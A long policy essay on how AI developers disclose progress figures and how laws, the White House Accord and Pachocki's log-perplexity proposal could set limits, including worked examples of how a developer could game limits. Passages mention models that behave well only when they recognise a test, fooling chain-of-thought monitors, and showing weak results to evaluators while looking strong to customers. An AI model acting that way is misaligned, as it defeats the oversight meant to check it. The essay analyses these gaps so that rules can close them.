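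Critics disagreed about how much this mattered. thezvi wanted fewer redactions but thought the report was still worth having. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was more critical. After OpenAI published its log-perplexity figures on 22 November, he said he strongly suspected that METR's unredacted report contained the equivalent figures for Anthropic. He had no inside information, but METR's list of the data it saw includes the history of "overall model strength in pretraining", which is roughly what log-perplexity measures. Calvin argued that such figures couldn't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to publish them, and that the public interest in them clearly outweighed any commercial concerns.

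Jakub Pachocki wrote in OpenAI's post that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on log-perplexity, which they can't easily do while everyone keeps the numbers secret. Publishing also benefited OpenAI, because its curve improves steeply in 2026 and made the company look strong. A company that is ahead loses less by revealing its position than one that has fallen behind.

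Later events mostly support Calvin on loss curves. Microsoft published its own score, and on 4 December, less than a month after METR's redacted report, Anthropic released a whole curve. But Calvin's argument doesn't extend to everything Anthropic removed. OpenAI gave one number per model, measured on private text, without disclosing the compute or methods behind it, so a rival can't learn from it how to lower its own number.

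Figures that are harmless separately can also reveal more together. If a company publishes the loss of each model and later the compute used to train each one, competitors can estimate how quickly its methods are improving. Anthropic removed estimates of this kind, among other things, from METR's report. So before releasing a figure, a company has to consider what is already public, and it can have a legitimate reason to withhold a figure that looks no more sensitive than one it has already published.

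### What the share offering changed

While METR was carrying out its assessment, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. On 1 June it submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before an offering. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, the public version followed on 26 October and an amendment on 2 November. METR's report came out three days later, before the shares went on sale.

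thezvi suggests that securities law may explain why Anthropic did not immediately match OpenAI's disclosure. After the offering it was in a quiet period, when companies say little in public beyond their filings, until 14 December. It also had to consider Section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets investors sue if a registration statement contained a false statement of material fact or omitted a material fact that it should have included. If Anthropic had published a loss curve in late November, investors could have asked why it was not in the S-1, and lawyers could have challenged every choice behind the numbers.

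This is a real drawback, but it evidently didn't amount to a ban. Anthropic published its finding that Claude led 26% of its research in September, more than three months after the confidential filing. McCandlish commented publicly on METR's results in the middle of the offering. The loss curve appeared ten days before the quiet period was due to end. Microsoft, whose shares have traded publicly for decades, had already released its own score. Neither McCandlish's statement nor the explanation METR quotes for the redactions mentions securities law.

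The offering had a clearer effect on how Anthropic described itself. The S-1 says that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators but leave the rest of pacing to the industry as a whole. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement. In September Amodei had told the public that AI's growing role in building AI was a reason to slow down, and in October investors read that failing to extend that role would be a business risk. Both statements may be true, but someone who read only one would have a poor idea of what Anthropic intends to do.

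Securities law also rewards companies for listing what could go wrong. In *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, Jarvis (2026) counted more than 90 pages of risk disclosures in Anthropic's filing, including "existential risks to humanity", but Thezvi thinks the filing plays down the danger considerably. The filing did give outsiders some figures that might otherwise have stayed private, such as Anthropic's commitments to buy compute, which Thezvi puts at roughly $800 billion. That figure is useful for forecasting future training runs, though Anthropic treats details of its current compute as too sensitive for its evaluators to publish.

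The process also seems to have made Anthropic's claims about its business more exact. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of the S-1. An early draft claimed "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history", a phrase Anthropic removed before the public filing. Revenue per employee was first based on a projection from recent sales, and later on past revenue. The article, written by a deal lawyer, attributes such changes to comments from SEC staff, although the comment letters are not yet public, and National Law Review cautions that companies make some edits for other reasons. Claims about the speed of AI research get no such review unless a company asks for one.

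### Between full publication and silence

A company can often publish a figure in a form that protects its most sensitive parts, for example by releasing an index instead of separate scores. METR's public report gives results on Anthropic's index for unreleased models under codenames such as Model 2, and The Indian Express reports that METR understood Anthropic to use different names internally. Readers can follow the overall curve without learning how a model did on any particular test. But they also can't see which abilities improved, and a dangerous jump in one skill might barely move the index. Even specialists can struggle to find out what an index contains. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wrote that he couldn't get a clear explanation of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's. His best guess was that Anthropic's has more coding and agent tasks,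 while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the high end.

Publishing only a rate of change, such as METR's 1.9, hides more, because readers learn whether progress has sped up but not how capable the models are. The rate also depends on the baseline period, and METR says its own may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can sometimes infer more by making assumptions, as Kwa did when he estimated researchers' productivity from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output.

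Delaying publication works well for trade secrets, because rivals often soon discover the same methods, but badly for warnings, especially when progress is accelerating. At 1.9 times the old rate of progress, a three-month delay hides what would once have been nearly six months of progress. Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says this would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. However, the report did include an unreleased model, Model 2, which scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview. A company can therefore disclose what a model can do within weeks, before it is ready to sell it.

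Ranges are useful if readers know what they mean. METR's rough range of 1.3 to 3 shows how uncertain its estimate is, but a company might also publish a range to conceal a figure it knows exactly. Readers can't tell the two kinds of range apart, so the company should say which it is giving. An upper limit alone can mislead even more, as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" did.

Confidential reports to government can contain exact figures, but the public benefits only if officials act on them. People may take a regulator's silence as reassurance even if nobody there has understood the report, and outside researchers can't correct mistakes in figures they never see. Each extra recipient also gives thieves another target. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got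 no sensitive information.

An evaluator can also publish its conclusion with a list of what the company withheld. How much this helps depends on what is missing. Lucas Sato of METR explained that its public evaluation of GPT-5 left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. By contrast, readers of the acceleration report learned that most of the best evidence was missing, so they knew to be more cautious.

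Lists of redactions can be incomplete. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. A list of redactions also omits anything the company never put in the report. For example, METR had no specific redactions to comment on in the February risk report, even though the report relied on non-public evidence.

It helps if the evaluator also judges the redactions. In October 2025, METR read both the full and the redacted drafts of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. When METR wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it saw all five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. Readers still have to trust METR, but someone outside the company has compared the two versions.

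### One series released three ways

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, count the AI-written code changes that went into use each quarter without a person reading them. The counts are in thousands.

| Quarter | Alder | Alder as a ratio to its first quarter | Birch | Cedar | Industry total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 40 | 58 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 38 | 50 | 92 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 36 | 42 | 86 |
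| 4 | 16 | 8 | 34 | 34 | 84 |

If all three publish raw values, readers can see that Alder's unread changes are doubling every quarter but are still fewer than half of Birch's. But raw values don't show what share of all changes went unread. If Alder's AI wrote 20,000 changes in the first quarter and 200,000 in the fourth, that share fell from 10% to 8%.

If they publish only ratios, Alder reports an eightfold rise and looks like the worst of the three, while Birch reports a 15% fall even though it has more than twice as many unread changes as Alder. Ratios also leave Alder's secret exposed to a single leak. If somebody leaks one value, such as the fourth quarter's 16,000, anyone can divide it by eight to get the first quarter's 2,000 and then work out the rest.

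The industry total falls by 16%, so a reader would conclude that supervision was improving and miss Alder's trend. If Alder's unread changes keep doubling for another year, they will reach 256,000 a quarter, about three times the current total for all three companies. METR's results show a milder version of this problem, since its estimate of the speed-up was lower when it included all developers' models.

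Totals also reveal more about individual companies in a small industry. Birch can subtract its own 34,000 from the total and learn that Alder and Cedar have 50,000 between them. If there were only two companies, each could work out the other's figure exactly. National statistics can combine thousands of firms, but there are only a handful of frontier developers.

### Choosing the figure before seeing it

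If Alder could choose a different form each quarter, it would probably publish its raw count in the first quarter, when 2,000 looks small beside Birch's 40,000, and point to the falling industry total by the fourth, all without publishing anything false.

A company that tracks many measures can also mislead people by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose it has ten independent indicators of safety. Its actual safety isn't changing, but each indicator is equally likely to rise or fall by chance in a given quarter. The chance that at least three of them improve is about 95%. The company could nearly always announce three encouraging results, and readers who didn't know about the other seven would think safety was steadily improving.

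The best protection is for companies to commit to a measure, its definition and its release dates before they know the results, so that readers can learn something from a missing figure. Anthropic has promised regular updates to its automation figures, but specific dates would make a late update much easier to notice. Pachocki's proposed limits also need a fixed definition of log-perplexity, because a developer that could redefine it each year could always stay within the limits.

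A fixed measure may stop being useful, as the share of code written by AI did at Google. A company can then publish the old and new measures side by side for a few quarters before dropping the old one. It could also agree in advance on narrow exceptions, such as delaying a figure that would expose a security weakness until staff have fixed it. It would say publicly whenever it used one.

Financial reporting already works much like this. Anthropic's public S-1 left its third-quarter revenue blank, along with its entire table of contractual obligations, which had also been blank in every confidential draft. Readers noticed immediately, and some accused the company of hiding a bad quarter. Thezvi thought it hadn't had time to finish its accounts. An amendment a week later filled most of the gaps and showed that revenue had grown 45% in three months, which was slow for Anthropic.

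SEC rules also limit how old the financial figures in an offering can be. According to National Law Review, Anthropic's accounts to 30 June would generally have become too old to use in its offering on 13 November. No similar limit applies to the figure of 26% for the share of research that Claude led in August, so people can go on quoting it long after the share has changed.

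## Writing measurements into rules and limits

A speed limit works only because other rules settle which devices the police may use, who tests those devices and how large the fine is. A limit on AI progress likewise needs rules that specify what is measured, the test method, the threshold, who reports and how often, who checks the result, and what happens when a developer crosses the threshold.

### Training compute

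Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, was the first measure that governments wrote into rules on frontier AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will.

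*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) gives the usual reasons for choosing compute. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, outsiders can verify it, and a high threshold spares small companies. A developer can estimate the compute for a run before starting it:

operations = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training

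Microsoft reportedly pretrained its MAI-Base-2 model on 16,000 chips in 38 days. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a plausible figure for recent hardware, pretraining used about 5.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well above the EU threshold and about half of the American one.

Deciding which operations to count is harder. If safety tests count, a developer close to the threshold has a reason to run fewer of them. If a model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher" model, a rule has to specify whether the teacher's training counts too. If training took 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the teacher and 5 × 10²⁵ for the student, each model is below a threshold of 10²⁶, but their total is above it.

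Better methods weaken any fixed compute threshold. If a given level of capability needs g times less compute each year, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C(0) ÷ g^t.

If g is 3, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the EU threshold. A developer could then build a much more capable model than the 2023 one without having to report it.

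This may already be happening in the United States, where California, New York and Illinois have adopted the 10²⁶ threshold from the revoked order. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train. If it counted operations the way these laws do, most of its releases that year were not legally "frontier models", although some advanced the frontier. Models can fall below the threshold because methods improve, even if no developer is trying to avoid the law.

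As training runs grow, many models well behind the frontier will also exceed the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above it will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that most frontier AI rules were written on the assumption that progress would come from more pretraining, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. The state laws partly address this by counting the compute used for reinforcement learning and other later training. They don't count the compute a model uses to answer a question, so a model that becomes more capable by reasoning for longer stays in the same legal category.

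The EU can correct for some of this because the Commission can change its threshold without a new law and can designate a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough. California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them.

### What the laws require

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. They must also document how much compute and energy the training used, and give these records to the EU's AI Office on request. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Developers that sign it send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries of these documents only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive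 commercial information.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires more public disclosure. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property in a single incident. When they release a frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report with summaries of their risk assessments.

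Developers must publish a transparency report only when they make a model available to third parties. If a company uses a model only internally, it gives the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. All three states require them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so the public learns least about internally used models, which are the most important ones for AI research automation.

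New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the office may adopt rules to implement the act, and from 2028 it will publish a yearly report of aggregated information about incidents.

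Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, which start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors may not have a financial interest in the developer, and they get unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. The developer can make them read the material on its premises and restrict their notes. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it but may redact it first, and the state also receives the redacted version.

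| Law | Public | Confidential | Pace or automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where necessary | Compute, full framework and model reports, serious incidents | A forecast and a description, but no required figure |
| California, SB 53 | Framework; transparency report at release | Internal-use summaries; incidents within 15 days | None |
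| New York, RAISE Act | Framework; transparency report at release | Internal-use summaries; incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Internal-use summaries; incidents within 72 hours | None |

All three states allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. California and Illinois require the developer to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the original for five years. The trade secret exemption is the broadest, and a developer could probably use it to withhold much of what Anthropic removed from METR's report, such as estimates of how quickly Anthropic's training methods were improving.

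None of these laws requires a figure for how fast a developer's models are improving or how much of its research is done by AI. The EU code comes closest. A developer must estimate in its framework when its models will reach the next level of risk, and describe in its model reports how it has used each model, including to develop other models. But the estimate is the company's own forecast, not a measured rate, and the description doesn't have to include a percentage.

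California's lawmakers wrote that they wanted "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the California State Assembly acknowledged in an analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Each developer chooses its own risk thresholds, and the state can fine it for not following them. If a developer adopted a threshold for the speed of its research, the state could enforce it, but the developer could change the threshold as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

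A legislature could add figures on pace without a new kind of law by requiring the quarterly summaries to include the share of research that AI leads and the change in a named capabilities index. New York's office might be able to require some of this by rule, though it can only make rules that implement the existing act. The figures would still be confidential unless the law required a public version.

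California's ban on developers making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk could also help, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It would be difficult to enforce. For example, Anthropic said publicly that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research, when its private estimate was that AI had sped it up by a factor of about two. Prosecutors would have to show that a statement about research speed was a statement about catastrophic risk, and Anthropic could reply that the statement matched its best guess.

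### The White House Accord

Federal policy has relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. By August the administration had a framework for the scheme but was keeping it private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework, arguing that Congress needed to read it before writing its own rules. Unless the framework is published, outsiders can't tell whether a company has met its standards.

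On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
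- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The Accord covers training, which is important because most duties under the state laws begin at release. But it has no threshold, reporting schedule, duty to publish or penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also sets no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore pick its auditor, agree on the tests and keep the results private. The auditors would check whether the controls operate as intended, and a company could pass that check however fast its models improved.

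The Accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A federal task force will also report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by about the beginning of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In November, Sam Altman suggested that the companies could discuss log-perplexity at their meetings. That would give the Accord a quantitative measure, and his own chief scientist had already made a proposal.

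### Pachocki's proposal

Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a first limit on development, based on log-perplexity (how badly a model predicts held-out text) and other measurements. They would promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. Further limits and milestones would follow. The proposal is an if-then commitment for the whole industry.

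He thinks the need is urgent because AI could make a series of fundamental discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring will keep up. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, describes the danger as a loop in which clever ideas lower log-perplexity, giving better models that come up with more clever ideas.

Log-perplexity has an advantage over automation figures as a basis for limits, because a limit on it applies in the same way whether a person or an AI system came up with an improvement. If a limit depended on how much of the research AI did, developers and regulators would have to agree on who deserved credit for each improvement.

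Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it acts and look for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models become better at recognising tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could make a poor monitor look good, so developers would need a way to show that the new monitor works in ordinary use.

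The proposal leaves out most of what a rule needs. Pachocki gives no figure for the first limit and does not present his range of 0.68 to 0.70 as a limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that nobody has specified how to measure the milestone or who would verify it. These gaps are understandable in a first proposal, but they let a developer endorse it without giving anything up.

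Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do. In November, thezvi complained that the company had stated this preference without naming a concrete alternative. Jared Kaplan objected in December that log-perplexity misses gains made after pretraining. Limits based on capability have had support for years. In a survey of 51 experts cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

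Capability tests also have a gap, because they cover only abilities that somebody thought to test. A rule could use both measures and stop a developer that crosses either limit. If the rule applied only when a developer crossed both limits, a developer could avoid it by exploiting a gap in either measure.

### How to obey a limit and keep improving

Suppose developers agreed to the following limit:

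*Until an outside evaluator confirms that monitoring has reached the agreed milestone, no developer may train a model whose log-perplexity at the end of pretraining is below 0.70 on a held-out sample of the developer's own code.*

This has a quantity, a threshold and an end, and it is more specific than anything in the Accord. Alder, an imaginary developer, has a model at 0.72 and wants a more capable one. Alder has several options.

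| What Alder does | Log-perplexity it reports | What the figure hides |
|---|---|---|
| Spends its extra compute on reinforcement learning | 0.72 | The model gains 22 points on a capabilities index |
| Switches from tokens of 4 bytes on average to tokens of 4.4 | 0.748 | The model would have scored 0.68 with the old tokens |
| Ends "pretraining" early and continues on similar text under another name | 0.705 | The finished model would score 0.68 |
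| Trains on less code like the test sample | 0.71 | The model has improved at biology and mathematics |

A limit on pretraining would give every developer a reason to choose the first option, which involves no trickery. The third exploits a problem Pachocki acknowledges, that new methods can blur the line between training phases.

For the second option, the calculation is

reported score = 0.68 × 4.4 ÷ 4 = 0.748.

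The model is no worse. Alder could have honest reasons for changing its tokens, so an outsider might not recognise the change as an evasion.

A better rule would close these gaps:

*No developer may have a model, released or not, that scores below 0.25 bits per byte on a text held by the evaluator, or more than 10 points above the developer's best model of 1 January 2027 on a named capabilities index. The evaluator tests every large model monthly, during and after training. If a model crosses either limit, the developer stops training and using it until the evaluator confirms that monitoring has reached the milestone.*

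The limit of 0.25 bits per byte is close to the old limit of 0.70 for tokens of four bytes, but Alder can no longer get around it by changing the tokens. With monthly tests, it doesn't matter what Alder calls each phase of training. Using a broad text held by somebody else also makes it harder for Alder to get around the limit by avoiding particular training data. The second limit would catch the gains from reinforcement learning. At the 15.5 points a year that Anthropic fitted to its models before Mythos Preview, 10 points is about eight months of progress, and at 1.9 times that rate, it is about four months.

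Alder could still get around the limit. If the index averaged coding and biology, and Alder's best model scored 170 in both, the limit would be 180. A new model with 195 in coding and 160 in biology would average 177.5 and pass, although its coding had improved by 25 points. Alder could also have the model tested with little time to reason and then give it much more time in daily use. To prevent this, the rule would need separate limits for the most dangerous abilities, and the evaluator would have to test each model with at least as much reasoning time as the company allows its own staff.

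The milestone creates similar problems, except that Alder now wants a high score. Suppose a monitor passes if it catches at least 95 of 100 staged sabotage attempts. A monitor that catches 90% of such attempts on average has about a 6% chance of passing. If Alder can run the test ten times, with new sabotage attempts each time, and report only the best result, that chance rises to about 45%. The evaluator should therefore count every run. It should also design the sabotage attempts, so that Alder can't choose easy ones.

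Even a rule that limited models' capabilities without loopholes would not control how fast a developer reached the limit. Alder could improve its models at full speed until then and prepare for the day the limit ended, when several months of delayed progress might arrive at once. Pachocki's successive limits would reduce this problem if the steps were small, but monitoring milestones would then be more frequent, and evaluators would need enough staff to check each one.

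### Why targets spoil measures

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A simple way to see why is to write a test score as

score = capability + effects specific to the test.

Differences between scores mostly reflect capability as long as nobody gains from changing the second term. Once money or permission depends on the score, companies look for the easiest way to change it, which is often to change the second term. The past correlation between score and capability is then weak evidence about the future, because it was observed when nobody had this incentive.

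This can happen without dishonesty. If a limit counts pretraining but not reinforcement learning, managers will move researchers to reinforcement learning because they can still make progress there. Choosing between acceptable methods can also distort results. Suppose the rule lets Alder pick one of ten suitable test texts, and a model's score varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.005. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.008 above the average, so if Alder picks that text, a model that should score 0.695 would typically score 0.703 and pass.

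A limit also reverses the usual incentive to score well. Companies normally want their models to look strong, so the usual worry is that test questions have leaked into the training data. Under a limit, they would want their models to look weak to the evaluator but strong to customers. Regulators should therefore compare what a company tells the evaluator with what it says elsewhere. Alder, for example, might tell investors that its new model is far ahead of the last one while telling the evaluator that it has barely improved.

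Keeping the test material from the developer and renewing it often prevents some of the easiest tricks. Unannounced testing also helps, because Alder can't prepare a weaker version of the model for it. Both steps add work. Every new test must be calibrated against the old one, or a change in scores might reflect only a change in the questions.

Using several measures makes it harder to manipulate all of them, but it also produces more false alarms. If each of five independent measures has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that a developer has crossed its limit, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. That is too high if one alarm stops a training run for months, but tolerable if it leads only to a week of closer inspection.

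Developers also have less reason to cheat if crossing a threshold leads only to a review than if they have to stop work. But the review could become a formality. One answer is to start with a review and reserve the severe penalty for concealing or manipulating a measurement, so that developers always do better by being honest.

Current fines are too small for that. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For the smallest of these companies, delaying a model by a month might put a tenth of that month's revenue at risk, or about $4 million. Even if the state were certain to catch a violation, the company would lose less money by paying the fine than by delaying the model.
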